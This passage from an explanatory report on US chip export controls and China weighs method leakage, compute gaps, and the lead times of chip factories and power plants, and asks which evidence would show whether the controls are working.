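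Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save more compute at larger scales, so a leaked method may also be worth less to the follower than to the leader. Diminishing returns, which the model omits, could have the opposite effect by reducing k as discoveries become harder. The model also omits methods that the leader learns from the follower. If the leader could use all of the follower's discoveries and none duplicated its own, d would rise from 1.1 to 1.6.

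Even complete leakage would not always close the gap in ability. Fogelson and colleagues study a case in which two developers share every improvement in methods and hardware, but only one keeps increasing its spending on compute. If ability rises with log C, where C is compute, the gap keeps growing. If it rises with log(log C), the gap becomes constant, and if it rises more slowly than that, the gap disappears. The same compute lead can therefore matter permanently for some uses of AI and hardly at all for others, depending on how ability in each use rises with compute.

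### Months for methods, years for factories

The loops run at very different speeds, so the controls can look successful or unsuccessful depending on when someone judges them.

| Change | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| A rival adopts a published method | Weeks to months |
| Training efficiency doubles, at a threefold gain a year | 8 months |
| A company builds and equips a chip factory | 2 to 4 years |
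| CXMT raises its HBM capacity from 5,000 to 100,000 wafers a month | 3 years |
| Huawei matches an earlier Nvidia chip | 3 to 4 years |
| A utility builds a large power station or transmission line | 3 to 10 years |

The gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 is a poor measure of how well the controls on chipmaking work, because Chinese developers still benefit from published methods, older Nvidia chips and rented chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to run out only this year, so the December 2024 memory controls will have their full effect on its production from 2027. The deadline for existing data centres under the November 2026 rule on chip rental also falls in 2027.

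For now, the inputs to AI development would provide better evidence. If the controls are working, Chinese developers should have fewer chips for experiments, release models less often and have to turn away customers. Several of these signs have already appeared, though company announcements cannot show how much of each delay the controls caused.

Total chip output will be a fairer test by 2030, because CXMT's new factories will have had time to expand and Huawei plans to release its first Ascend chip with stacked logic that year. Market share inside China will still be a poor measure, and any comparison should account for what China would have built without the controls.

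The pace of AI progress affects how much a delay matters. According to Pistillo and colleagues, leading developers expect AI agents to take over all of their AI research between 2027 and 2028. If they are right and methods leak slowly, a lead in those years could matter more than anything Huawei achieves by 2030. If human decisions or a shortage of new ideas slow research, the early lead will matter less relative to the growth of China's chip industry. If Huawei makes more than the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, the loop from lost sales to better Chinese chips will have been stronger than the 2026 evidence suggests.
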